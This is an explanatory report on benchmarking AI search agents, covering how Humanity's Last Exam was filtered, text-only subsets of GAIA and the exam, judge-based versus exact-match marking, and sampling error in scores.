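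1. Every move is exactly as likely as its reverse, because both depend only on how many neighbours the fixed end has. If all positions are equally likely at one step, they stay equally likely at the next. This holds for any graph, so it doesn't matter whether all points have the same number of neighbours.
2. The marker must also be able to reach every position. It can't do this in a graph made of separate pieces, which rules out "all non-bipartite regular graphs", since some of these are in pieces.
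3. In a bipartite graph, the points form two groups and edges only run between the groups. End 0 always stays in the group where it started, so the marker can never turn around. This rules out the three options that include bipartite graphs.
4. Only the connected non-bipartite graphs are left.

A search engine could supply the definitions, but the agent would have to work out the argument itself. It could also run code to simulate the marker on the corners and edges of a cube, which form a bipartite graph. The simulation would show that half the positions never occur.

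### How the organisers chose the questions

Nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and made everyone with an accepted question a co-author.

Contributors first had to test each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Questions without images also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. A question with a short exact answer could go forward only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could still go forward if one model got it right, since that might have been a lucky guess.

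The roughly 13,000 questions that passed went to reviewers with graduate degrees. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Nature version of the exam's paper, reports that the reviewers narrowed these to about 6,000 candidates, from which the organisers took the public exam and a private set. Reviewers usually spent only three to five minutes on a question and didn't have to check solutions that would take longer, so some wrong reference answers got through.

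The organisers also tried to keep out questions that a simple web search could answer, but they told reviewers to allow questions whose answers could be found in research papers, journals or books. They treated a question as too easy if it was hard only because the models being tested had no calculator and couldn't run a computer program. These rules removed many of the questions on which tools would help most. They left in questions that an agent can answer by searching the academic literature. The search tools of early 2025 did this poorly, and current agents do it much better.

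In the finished exam, 24% of the questions are multiple-choice with at least five options, and the rest need a short exact answer. About 14% come with an image, which leaves 2,158 text-only questions. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, and no other subject makes up more than 11%. An agent that improves by ten points in mathematics alone gains about four points overall, while the same improvement in the humanities and social sciences would add less than one point.

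### What the model filter did to early scores

Suppose two models, A and B, can each answer 60 of 100 draft questions. The organisers test only A and keep the 40 questions it missed, so A will score 0% on the finished exam. If B's strengths are unrelated to A's, B will answer about 24 of the 40 and score 60%. If B can answer exactly the same questions as A, it will also score 0%. The questions that real models can answer partly overlap, so B would score between 0% and 60%. It would look better than A only because the organisers didn't use it to filter the questions.

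The first scores were so low because the models tested had also been used in the filter. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. University of Sydney (2026) wrote that "the low scores were the point". The scores aren't zero because a model can miss a question once and get it right the next time. For exact-answer questions, the score of a model in the filter is roughly how often it succeeds on a second try after failing the first. Phan and colleagues therefore warn against reading much into small changes near zero.

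The filter could even lower a model's score below chance. If every multiple-choice question had five options, an agent that guessed at random on those and left the rest blank would score 4.8%, well above GPT-4o's score. GPT-4o scored lower because the filter had kept multiple-choice questions on which it and the other models tended to pick a wrong option.

But the filter doesn't fully explain the low scores. Grok 2 wasn't used in it and still scored only 3.0%, so the questions were hard for other models of the time. O3-mini wasn't used in the filter either, and it is unclear how much of its lead over o1 comes from selection. On the text-only questions, o3-mini at high effort scored 13.4% and o1 scored 7.8%. O3-mini led in mathematics, 18.6% to 7.4%, but trailed in the humanities and social sciences, 5.2% to 8.8%. A filter that lowered o1's scores equally in every subject wouldn't produce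 this pattern, so some of o3-mini's lead is probably real skill at mathematics.

Selecting questions that existing models failed also makes progress since then look faster than it was. GPT-5 later scored 25.3% without tools, about three times o1's score, but the filter had removed questions that o1 answered correctly, and GPT-5 wasn't part of that filter. Comparisons between two later models are more reliable. A newer model may still fail some of the same questions as an older one from the same company, which would put OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at a slight disadvantage against companies with no model in the filter. This should matter less now that the best models answer more than half of the questions correctly.

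### Early scores refer to a different exam

The exam has changed size since its release, and some published scores refer to versions that no longer exist.

| Version | Public questions | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 3,000 | First release |
| Before April 2025 | 2,700 | Count after expert review, according to Scale AI |
| 3 April 2025 | 2,500 | Organisers removed reported errors and easily searched questions, and replaced some of them |
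| HLE-Rolling, 17 September 2026 | A separate version | Organisers fixed more errors and swapped some easy questions for harder ones from the private set |

The change in April 2025 matters most for search agents, because it filtered the questions a second time, now using models that could search. According to Scale AI's page on the exam, the organisers ran search-enabled versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, as well as Perplexity's Sonar models, and flagged each question that a model got right with search but wrong without it. People then checked the flagged questions and removed those whose answers were easy to find online.

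Fortune (2025) reported in February that OpenAI's Deep Research had scored 26.6% on an exam of "over 3,000 questions". That score was about twice the best without tools at the time, but the exam still included the easily searched questions. As an invented example, suppose Deep Research answered 798 of 3,000 questions correctly, including 200 of 500 that the organisers later dropped. Its score on the remaining 2,500 would be 23.9%.

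Scale AI says that models scored about the same before and after the change. This is good evidence that the change had little effect on the scores of models without tools, the kind its leaderboard tests. It doesn't show that a search agent's score would also have stayed about the same.

### The same model with and without tools

The best way to measure what tools add is to run the same model on the same questions with and without them. R&D World's figures from Anthropic's system cards include both scores for two 2026 models. The table also shows three models that Chen and colleagues tested on BrowseComp-Plus with the strong retriever. The last column gives the rise in score with tools as a share of the questions the model missed without them.

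| Model | Benchmark | Without tools | With tools | Rise in points | Share of missed questions gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Humanity's Last Exam | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 | 13% |
| GPT-5 | BrowseComp-Plus | 26.2% | 70.1% | 43.9 | 59% |
| o3 | BrowseComp-Plus | 19.5% | 63.5% | 44.0 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4 | BrowseComp-Plus | 2.4% | 36.1% | 33.7 | 35% |

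These models don't need tools for most of their score on Humanity's Last Exam. Mythos Preview's score without tools is 88% of its score with tools, and Mythos 5's is 91%. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5's is only 37%. The comparison is inexact because the models differ and BrowseComp-Plus guarantees that its collection contains the evidence, but the gap is far too large for these differences to explain.

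A high score on Humanity's Last Exam is weak evidence that an agent searches well, because a strong model will score well even if the scaffold around it adds little. To show what the scaffold adds, a team has to report the same model's score without it, on the same questions and with the same judge.

The rise also isn't all due to search. According to a summary of Anthropic's system card on Hugo Bowne's website, Mythos Preview could search the web, open pages, run code and use up to 3 million tokens per question, with its context compressed every 50,000 tokens. Anthropic tested it only with all of this or with none of it. Some of the 7.9 points probably come from code, as in the question about the marker on a graph, and some may come from being able to use more tokens. Anthropic blocked known online sources of the answers and marked an answer wrong if the agent had taken it from one.

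The rise is also a net figure, because a misleading page can make an agent miss a question it would have answered correctly from memory. Mythos Preview's net gain of about 200 correct answers could mean that it gained 200 and lost none, or gained 300 and lost 100.

Measuring how much tools help requires scores with and without them from the same tester. For Claude Opus 4.7, There's An AI For That's page on the exam lists Anthropic's own score of 46.9% but doesn't show whether the model had tools. Scale AI's score for the same model is 36.2%, according to Wikipedia's article on the exam. Subtracting one from the other might suggest that tools added almost 11 points, more than Anthropic found for either Mythos model. The difference could come from tools, the amount of reasoning allowed or the judge. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Scale AI's score is two points higher than Google's own.

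Leaderboards often mix these conditions. Zoom set up its *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* partly because Scale AI's leaderboard leaves out agents with tools, and partly because other lists put scores on the full exam next to text-only scores. LLM Reference now keeps two separate lists. Its *HLE No Tools* list gives GPT-5.5 41.4%, while its *HLE With Tools* list has Kimi K3.1 Pro at the top with a score of 70.0% from October 2026. These two scores don't show which model is better, because only the second was measured with tools.

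Safety rules can lower a score too. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam's questions in an independent test and scored 53%. If every refusal counted as a wrong answer, the model got 58% of the other questions right. This is close to the 59.0% that Mythos 5, which has the same weights, scored without tools.

### Which subjects should gain most from search?

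None of these with-tools results is split by subject, so the evidence here is indirect. Scores without tools show where different kinds of model do poorly. DeepSeek-R1 is much larger than o3-mini and should remember more facts, while o3-mini is especially good at step-by-step problems. Neither could read images, so both took the text-only questions.

| Subject | Share of exam | o3-mini, high effort | DeepSeek-R1 |
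|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 41% | 18.6% | 9.1% |
| Biology and medicine | 11% | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| Computer science and AI | 10% | 8.4% | 7.5% |
| Physics | 9% | 15.3% | 5.4% |
| Humanities and social science | 9% | 5.2% | 10.4% |
| Other | 9% | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| Chemistry | 7% | 9.0% | 5.0% |
| Engineering | 4% | 6.5% | 14.5% |

O3-mini did about twice as well as DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics and nearly three times as well in physics, but only half as well in the humanities and social sciences. This would make sense if models fail humanities questions mainly because they lack facts, where search should help, and mathematics questions mainly because they reason poorly. The evidence in the humanities is thin, though, because the gap there is only about ten questions, compared with about 93 in mathematics.

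If tools added nothing in mathematics, Mythos Preview would have had to gain about 13 points on the rest of the exam to gain 7.9 overall. That is plausible for subjects where the literature contains many of the answers. But code can help with mathematics even when search can't, for example by checking small cases, so the gain on the rest of the exam was probably less than 13 points.

Even subjects that sound like pure reasoning include recall questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how models reason about physics, reviewed 144 text-only physics questions with exact answers and removed 45 (31%) because they didn't need several steps of physical reasoning. Some of these asked for a remembered fact, such as the exponents on certain terms in a little-known theory. An agent could copy such an answer if it found the right paper, but it would still have to work out the answers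 to most of the other 99 questions.

### The three benchmarks side by side

A better search engine should help an agent most on BrowseComp, and a better reasoning model should help it most on Humanity's Last Exam. GAIA scores depend more than the other two on whether the agent can use many different tools without making mistakes.

| | BrowseComp | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search depth | Deep: often dozens of searches, with no name to start from | Moderate: 76% of questions need browsing, usually from a clear starting point | Often none: current models answer most of the questions they get right without searching |
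| Reasoning | Choosing which clue to follow and rejecting wrong candidates | Carrying out a plan of several simple steps | Long arguments and calculations, often at graduate level |
| Specialist knowledge | Little: the facts are obscure but easy to understand | Little | A great deal, in over a hundred subjects |
| Files and images | None attached | 109 attached files; 30% of questions need images, audio or video | An image with about 14% of questions |

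## What do text-only subsets leave out, and how does that move scores?

Many search agents run on text-only models, which can't by themselves handle the questions in GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam that depend on images or recordings. A developer can leave these questions out or add a second model to interpret the files. MiroMind, a company that trains open search agents, adds GPT-4o when it runs GAIA's full validation set. According to *MiroThinker*, the documentation for MiroMind's models, GPT-4o turns each attached image, recording or video into a written description for the search model to use. The score then depends partly on how well GPT-4o describes these files, so a team that mainly wants to test searching has a good reason to drop such questions.

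A text-only score still depends on which tools the agent uses. MiroMind tested its 32-billion-parameter model with free tools and then with commercial ones, which it used mainly for images and audio and for some difficult reasoning steps. The score rose from 45.9% to 48.9% on the full validation set and slightly more, from 54.1% to 57.9%, on the text-only subset.

### How 103 questions became a convention

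The usual text-only version of GAIA comes from *WebThinker* by Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), a paper on an agent built around the text-only model QwQ-32B. They tested the agent on 103 text-only questions from the validation set and used another model, Qwen2.5-72B, to judge the answers.

Other teams soon needed scores on the same 103 questions. In *Cognitive Kernel-Pro*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported results on all 165 validation questions and on the 103, where they could compare their small model with the WebDancer and WebSailor agents. MiroMind named the subset GAIA-Text-103. In its guide to running the subset, *GAIA Validation Text-Only*, the company asks later testers to keep WebThinker's marking method too, so that comparisons are fair. Cai and colleagues cite WebThinker for their choice of questions. In September 2026, Liu and colleagues still used the 103 as their main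 GAIA test. They ran all 165 only to compare a GPT-5 version of their agent with earlier systems, and for that run they added tools for images, documents and audio.

This convention is hard to abandon, because a new agent without a score on the 103 questions can't be compared with the older ones. It also has an advantage over letting each team pick its own questions, since everyone who follows it uses the same list.

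### The missing questions

The 103 questions include fewer of the hard ones. The number at each level can be worked out from WebThinker's results. Its best agent scored 56.4%, 50.0% and 16.7% on levels 1, 2 and 3, which fits 22 correct out of 39, 26 out of 52 and 2 out of 12. These add up to 50 out of 103, or 48.5%, which matches the overall score Li and colleagues report.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All |
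|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full validation set | 53 | 86 | 26 | 165 |
| Text-only subset | 39 | 52 | 12 | 103 |
| Left out | 14 | 34 | 14 | 62 |
| Share left out | 26% | 40% | 54% | 38% |

Only 12 questions are left in Level 3, so each is worth 8.3 points of that level's score. WebThinker got two right both before and after training, as did an older agent, Search-o1.

NEAR AI's *GAIA validation split (nearai-bench packaging)*, a repackaged copy of the questions, lists only 38 attachments among the 165, so at least 24 of the 62 missing questions have no file attached. Most of these probably need a picture or video that the agent has to find online, like the NASA photograph of the two astronauts.

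NEAR AI also distributes its own "text-only subset" of 152 questions. The subset leaves out only the 13 validation questions that NEAR AI describes as needing image, audio or video understanding. Across all of GAIA, 34 of the 466 questions have an image, recording or video attached, and at that rate the validation set would have about 12. NEAR AI therefore seems to have removed little more than the questions with such an attachment. At least 25 of the 152 questions still come with a file, presumably a document or spreadsheet in most cases.

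A paper could call a score on either version "text-only GAIA", but the two scores can be very different. Suppose an agent can't open attached files but answers 60% of all other questions correctly. If none of the 103 questions has an attachment, it will score about 60% on them. At most 127 of the 152 questions have no attachment, so on that version it will answer at most about 76 correctly, a score of 50%.

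Even the stricter version can require more than reading text. Cai and colleagues, who tested only on the 103, describe a question about which countries had gross savings above 35% of GDP in every year from 2001 to 2010, according to the World Bank. The question comes with no file, but their agent had to find a data file on the World Bank's website, download it and filter it with a short program. When they removed the part of the agent that analyses data, it lost three correct answers out of 81. When they removed the part that operates a web browser and looks at screenshots, it lost seven. Some of those seven may have depended on clicking and scrolling rather than on seeing the page, but they show that an agent with only basic search and page-reading tools is at a disadvantage even on "text-only" questions.

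### How much does the mix of levels explain?

Level 1 makes up 38% of the text-only subset but 32% of the full validation set, so an agent should score a little higher on the subset even if the missing questions are no harder than others at their level. To isolate this effect, one can take an agent's accuracy at each level and weight it by the number of questions in each set. GPT-5 with search, in repeated runs by Mustahsan and colleagues, scored 62.3% on Level 1, 54.2% on Level 2 and 44.2% on Level 3:

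- Full set: (53 × 62.3 + 86 × 54.2 + 26 × 44.2) / 165 = 55.2%
- Text-only subset: (39 × 62.3 + 52 × 54.2 + 12 × 44.2) / 103 = 56.1%

The mix of levels raises the score by 0.9 points here. For any agent, the rise is about 0.016 × (a₁ − a₂) + 0.041 × (a₁ − a₃), where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are its accuracies on Levels 1, 2 and 3. The rise depends mostly on how much worse the agent does on Level 3 than on Level 1. It can be at most 5.7 points, which happens when an agent gets every Level 1 question right and all the others wrong.

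Real agents come nowhere near that. The table shows the same calculation for three more results listed in *InternAgent-1.5* (2026), a paper on a scaffold for scientific research.

| Agent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | With the full set's mix | With the subset's mix | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with search | 62.3% | 54.2% | 44.2% | 55.2% | 56.1% | 0.9 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 74.3% | 69.1% | 47.6% | 67.4% | 68.5% | 1.2 |
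| InternAgent-1.5 with Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini | 92.5% | 89.5% | 61.5% | 86.1% | 87.4% | 1.3 |
| InternAgent-1.5 with Qwen3-235B | 69.8% | 60.5% | 30.8% | 58.8% | 60.5% | 1.8 |

If an agent scores much more than a point or two higher on the 103 text-only questions than on all 165, the rest of the gap must come from the kind of question removed, the marking or luck.

The calculation can also show which questions a score covers. OpenAI's published overall score for Deep Research, 67.4%, matches the full set's mix of questions, not the subset's, but Li and colleagues list it in the same table as their own results on the subset's 103 questions.

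### A judge in place of exact match

WebThinker's 103 questions also brought a change in marking. On the official leaderboard, Hugging Face uses what it calls "quasi exact match". EvalScope, a testing toolkit that copies the official scorer, documents the rules:

- If the reference answer is a number, the scorer removes dollar signs, percent signs and commas from the agent's answer and requires exactly the same number.
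- If the reference answer contains a comma or semicolon, the scorer treats it as a list, splits both answers at those marks and compares them item by item.
- For any other text, it ignores spaces, capital letters and punctuation.

An agent that writes "St. Petersburg" where the reference answer is "Saint Petersburg" gets no credit under these rules. Neither does an agent that answers the astronaut question with "White; 5,876", because the scorer splits this into three items and the reference answer, "White; 5876", into two. NEAR AI points out that when the reference answer is "3,676", the scorer splits it into 3 and 676 and marks "3676" wrong. NEAR AI advises testers to keep this fault, because fixing it would make new scores incomparable with published ones.

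A judge would normally accept all three answers, so replacing exact match with a judge should raise most scores. How much they rise depends on how carefully an agent follows the formatting instructions and on which model does the judging.

Readers can no longer infer from the number of questions how a team marked them. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) ran all 165 questions but combined answer matching with a check of the meaning. The code in *test_gaia_eval*, from Hazy Research, a group at Stanford University, tries exact match and can fall back on a language model. Such a combination can accept a correct answer in the wrong format, so its scores should be closer to a judge's than to the official scorer's.

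### The same models on 103 and 165 questions

MiroMind has published scores for the same models on both sets. Each score in the table is an average over eight runs. MiroMind used a judge to score the 103-question set and the official scorer for the 165-question set.

| Model | 103 questions, judge | 165 questions, official scorer | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, before MiroMind's training | 26.7% | 26.4% | 0.3 |
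| MiroThinker-8B | 44.8% | 35.4% | 9.4 |
| MiroThinker-14B | 46.6% | 39.2% | 7.4 |
| MiroThinker-32B | 54.1% | 45.9% | 8.2 |
| MiroThinker-32B with commercial tools | 57.9% | 48.9% | 9.0 |

The trained models scored 7 to 9 points higher on the text-only subset. The mix of levels probably explains one or two of these points. The rest could come from leaving out harder questions among the missing 62 or from using a more forgiving judge. Their effects can't be separated using the table because the questions and the judge changed together.

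Results for the untrained model, Qwen3-32B, suggest that the missing questions matter more than the marking. If marking explained all of the remaining 7 points for MiroThinker-32B, the official scorer would have to reject about one in eight of the roughly 56 answers, out of 103, that the judge accepted. Rejecting the same share of Qwen3-32B's correct answers would alone give that model a gap of more than 3 points, but its whole gap is 0.3. MiroMind trained its models to search and read text, which may have helped much less with questions about pictures and recordings.

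This argument isn't conclusive, because training may also have changed how the models word their answers. Liu and colleagues found that their judge agreed with most human annotators on 49 of 50 GAIA answers, but this doesn't show how many of the answers the judge accepted would have failed exact match. To measure that directly, a team would only have to save an agent's answers to the 103 questions and mark them with both the judge and exact match.

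Teams also differ in which run they report. MiroMind reports both the best of three runs and the average of eight, and says this follows the practice of WebThinker and other projects. An early version of its 8B model scored 44.7% on the 103 questions in its best run and 40.1% on average. That 4.6-point gap is several times larger than the effect of the mix of difficulty levels.

### Humanity's Last Exam without its images

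The text-only version of Humanity's Last Exam leaves out 342 questions. Converting the scores by subject in *InternAgent-1.5* back into counts shows which subjects the missing questions come from.

| Subject | Full exam | Text-only subset | Share left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1,021 | 976 | 4% |
| Biology and medicine | 280 | 222 | 21% |
| Computer science and AI | 241 | 224 | 7% |
| Other | 233 | 176 | 24% |
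| Physics | 230 | 202 | 12% |
| Humanities and social science | 219 | 193 | 12% |
| Chemistry | 165 | 101 | 39% |
| Engineering | 111 | 64 | 42% |
| All | 2,500 | 2,158 | 14% |

Removing questions with images affects chemistry and engineering most, probably because their questions often include drawings of molecules or diagrams of devices. Mathematics, where search probably helps least, loses almost no questions, so its share rises from 41% of the full exam to 45% of the text-only subset.

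The change in the mix of subjects has only a small effect on the overall score. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 38.0% on the text-only questions. It would score 37.4% with the same accuracy in each subject but the full exam's mix of subjects.

Some testers count 2,154 text-only questions in Humanity's Last Exam instead of 2,158. This difference is harmless because four questions can't move a score by more than 0.2 points. The count can even vary within one paper. InternAgent-1.5 with Qwen3-235B has a text-only score of 15.04%, which matches 324 correct answers out of 2,154. No number of correct answers out of 2,158 gives that score, since 324 gives 15.01% and 325 gives 15.06%. The scaffold's other two text-only scores fit 2,158, so perhaps four attempts failed to run with Qwen3-235B.

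Li and colleagues sampled 500 of the text-only questions to save effort, and MiroMind now lists this much smaller set as a separate benchmark, HLE-Text-500.

### Paired scores on the exam

Several developers have reported scores on both the full exam and the text-only subset. Subtracting a system's correct text-only answers from its correct answers on the full exam shows roughly how it did on the 342 questions with images. The MiroFlow scores come from MiroMind's *MiroFlow v0.2* (2025).

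| System | Text-only | Full exam | Gap in points | Questions with images, worked back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro alone | 38.0% | 38.0% | 0.0 | 38% |
| InternAgent-1.5 with Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini | 40.9% | 40.0% | 0.9 | 35% |
| InternAgent-1.5 with o4-mini | 36.1% | 34.5% | 1.6 | 25% |
| InternAgent-1.5 with Qwen3-235B | 15.0% | 14.8% | 0.2 | 14% |
| MiroFlow | 29.5% | 27.2% | 2.3 | 13% |
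| MiroThinker v0.2 | 19.1% | 17.8% | 1.3 | 10% |

On Humanity's Last Exam, full and text-only scores differ little even for systems that do badly with images, because only about 14% of the questions have images. MiroFlow got about 30% of the text-only questions right and about 13% of those with images, but its full score was only 2.3 points below its text-only score. If an agent scores ten points lower on the omitted questions than on the text-only ones, its full score will be 1.4 points below its text-only score on the exam and 3.8 points below on GAIA, where the subset leaves out 38% of the questions.

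A text-only score can also make a scaffold look more helpful than it is. Gemini 3 Pro alone correctly answered 820 text-only questions and 131 questions with images. InternAgent-1.5, a scaffold that uses Gemini 3 Pro together with o4-mini, correctly answered 882 and 118. The scaffold added 2.9 points on the text-only subset but only 2.0 on the full exam. The loss of 13 correct answers on the image questions could be luck, or the scaffold could handle images worse than Gemini does alone.

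### When a table mixes the two

Cai and colleagues compare their score of 51.7% on the text-only subset of Humanity's Last Exam with MiroFlow's 27.2% on the full exam, although MiroMind had also published a text-only score of 29.5% for MiroFlow. Comparing the two text-only scores would reduce their lead from 24.5 points to 22.2, but they would still be ahead.

Sometimes it isn't clear which set a score belongs to. MiroMind lists the agent Kimi-Researcher's 26.9% on the exam as a text-only result, while *InternAgent-1.5* lists it as a full-exam result. Judging by the paired scores above, the mistake probably makes a difference of no more than two or three points.

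The same kind of mistake can be more serious on GAIA. InternAgent-1.5 describes MiroThinker's 80.8% as a text-only score, but MiroMind reports it for all 165 questions. The paper also lists the agents WebDancer and WebShaper under the validation set, with Level 3 scores of 25.0% and 16.6%. Those scores match three and two correct answers out of the 12 Level 3 questions in the text-only subset. Neither score is possible with the 26 Level 3 questions in the full set, so both agents must have been tested on the subset.

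MiroMind tested MiroThinker v1.0 on GAIA's 103 text-only questions and the newer v1.5 on all 165, so the scores it announced, 81.9% for v1.0 and 80.8% for v1.5, are also easy to misread as a small decline.

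## Why do researchers run random samples, and how much error does a sample add?

Teams mainly draw a random sample because they can't afford to run the full set. The sample contains each kind of question in roughly the same proportion as the full set, so it avoids the score shifts that come from dropping questions with images or files.

The Princeton researchers who run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard record the fees they pay model providers for each run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) collects these fees for 32 agents on GAIA's 165 validation questions. The median run cost $140, or $0.85 per question, and the most expensive cost $2,829, or about $17 per question.

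A team can afford a single $140 run, but most teams run a benchmark more than once. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts across nine benchmarks, with only one run for each combination of model and scaffold. They did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, a web-navigation benchmark, because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

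BrowseComp has nearly eight times as many questions as GAIA's validation set. At GAIA's median price per question, a full BrowseComp run would cost about $1,100, and a run of the text-only questions in Humanity's Last Exam would cost about $1,800. BrowseComp probably costs more than $1,100, since its questions require longer searches.

Many teams therefore run far fewer questions. The WebThinker team used 500 questions from the exam. In *QUEST*, a paper on a family of open search agents, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) drew 130 questions at random from each of BrowseComp, BrowseComp-Plus and the text-only exam. They used these samples to compare versions of their own agent and ran the full sets for their headline scores. BrowseComp-Small, the set from *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*, has 60 test questions.

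### How far off a random sample can be

Suppose an agent gets a share p of a benchmark's questions right, and a tester draws n questions from the benchmark at random. Each drawn question scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The variance of that score, its average squared distance from p, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p).

If the draws are independent, their variances add up, so the number of correct answers has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n to get a percentage score divides the variance by n². The standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and p, is the square root of the result:

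SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

About 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of p, and testers usually report that distance as the margin of error. Because n is under a square root, halving the error requires four times as many questions. Running 130 BrowseComp questions instead of 1,266 cuts the cost by 90% and about triples the error.

This formula assumes an endless supply of questions. Miller (2024) makes that assumption explicitly in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* because he wants to estimate general ability. The formula overstates the error for a tester who only wants the score on the full set. That set has N questions and the tester never draws the same one twice, so a sample of all N would have no sampling error.

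That fact is enough to work out the correction. Let c be the covariance of two draws, which measures how far they vary together. A sample of all N questions has a variance of zero, so Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)c = 0, and c = −p(1 − p)/(N − 1). The number of correct answers among n draws then has a variance of np(1 − p) + n(n − 1)c. Putting in the value of c shows that the standard error shrinks by a factor of

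√((N − n) / (N − 1))

For 130 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, the factor is 0.95. The correction makes a big difference only when the sample is a large share of the set. The table gives 95% margins in percentage points, with the correction in the last column.

| Questions run | Example | Agent scores 50% | Agent scores 90% | Agent scores 50%, as an estimate of the full-set score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
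| 60 | BrowseComp-Small test questions | ±12.7 | ±7.6 | ±12.4 |
| 103 | GAIA text-only subset | ±9.7 | ±5.8 | Not a random sample |
| 130 | QUEST's BrowseComp sample | ±8.6 | ±5.2 | ±8.1 |
| 200 | BrowseMaster's BrowseComp sample | ±6.9 | ±4.2 | ±6.4 |
| 500 | WebThinker's exam sample | ±4.4 | ±2.6 | ±3.8 |
| 1,266 | All of BrowseComp | ±2.8 | ±1.7 | 0 |
| 2,158 | All text-only exam questions | ±2.1 | ±1.3 | 0 |

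The zeros mean only that there are no more questions to draw. Luck in the attempts remains.

The 60 questions in BrowseComp-Small were chosen to match BrowseComp's mix of topics, so they aren't a plain random sample. Matching the mix usually reduces the error a little, but with so few questions the error is still large.

Unlike a subset picked using earlier agents' results, a random sample lets the tester calculate its likely error before running anything.

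### Can BrowseComp separate 90.8% from 91.2%?

Claude Opus 5's published BrowseComp score is 90.8% and Kimi K3's is 91.2%, a difference of about five questions out of 1,266.

Each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The variances of two separate scores add, so the difference between them has a standard error of √(0.81² + 0.80²) = 1.14 points and a margin of ±2.2 points. Two equally good agents would differ by at least 0.4 points about 70% of the time.

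Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference δ. For two separate scores with one attempt per question, it comes to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / δ²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For scores of 90.8% and 91.2%, n is about 80,000 questions. No one will write a version of BrowseComp that large, so we can't tell from the two totals which agent is better.

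Both agents answered all 1,266 questions, so a comparison of their scores on these exact questions has no error from sampling questions. But each agent would still get a slightly different score if it ran again. To estimate how different, we have to separate the variation between runs from the variation caused by the choice of questions.

### More questions or more attempts?

Suppose two agents both score 50%. One always gets the same half of the questions right, so its score on a sample depends entirely on which questions the tester draws. The other has a 50% chance on every question at each attempt, so its score depends entirely on luck in the attempts.

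Real agents fall somewhere in between, and Miller splits their variance accordingly. If an agent has a chance x of answering a particular question, the between-question variance σ_b² is the variance of x across questions. The attempt variance σ_w² is the average of x(1 − x). Together they add up to p(1 − p). With n questions and T attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

σ_b² / n + σ_w² / (nT)

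If the total number of attempts, nT, is fixed, the second term is fixed too, and only a larger n can shrink the first. It is therefore better to try many questions once than a few questions many times. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example in which σ_b² is five times σ_w² and the budget covers 400 attempts. Trying 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than trying 10 questions 40 times each.

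They also measured both variances on GAIA, for GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search. Each agent attempted every validation question 64 times, for a total of 10,560 attempts per agent, which would cost about $9,000 at the leaderboard's median price. They report the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the total variance that comes from differences between questions. The attempt variance below is calculated from the other figures.

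| Level | Agent | Accuracy | Between-question variance | Attempt variance | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.100 | 0.078 | 0.561 |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.185 | 0.054 | 0.774 |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.119 | 0.061 | 0.662 |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.187 | 0.064 | 0.745 |
| 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.019 | 0.044 | 0.304 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.160 | 0.094 | 0.629 |

Differences between questions account for most of the variance in every case except GPT-4o on Level 3. For GPT-5 over all three levels, the variance between questions is about 0.182 and the variance between attempts is about 0.066. The next table uses these two values to compare ways of using the same budget. Its last column applies the correction for a finite set only to the variance between questions, because an agent can always make another attempt.

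| Questions × attempts | Total attempts | Standard error for general ability | Standard error for the full-set score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 × 5 | 165 | 7.7 points | 7.0 points |
| 55 × 3 | 165 | 6.1 points | 5.1 points |
| 165 × 1 | 165 | 3.9 points | 2.0 points |
| 165 × 4 | 660 | 3.5 points | 1.0 point |
| 165 × 64 | 10,560 | 3.3 points | 0.2 points |

Once a team has used every question, it can reduce the error only by repeating them. Running each question four times halves the error in the full-set score but barely reduces the error in the estimate of general ability. With 165 questions, that second error can't fall below about 3.3 points.

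The same split resolves the objection about BrowseComp. Nobody has published BrowseComp's ICC, but if it were 0.75, as it is for GPT-5 on most of GAIA, the difference between two agents scoring near 91% would have a margin of error of ±1.1 points from luck in the attempts alone. That margin is still more than twice the 0.4-point gap between 90.8% and 91.2%.

### What a low ICC does and doesn't mean

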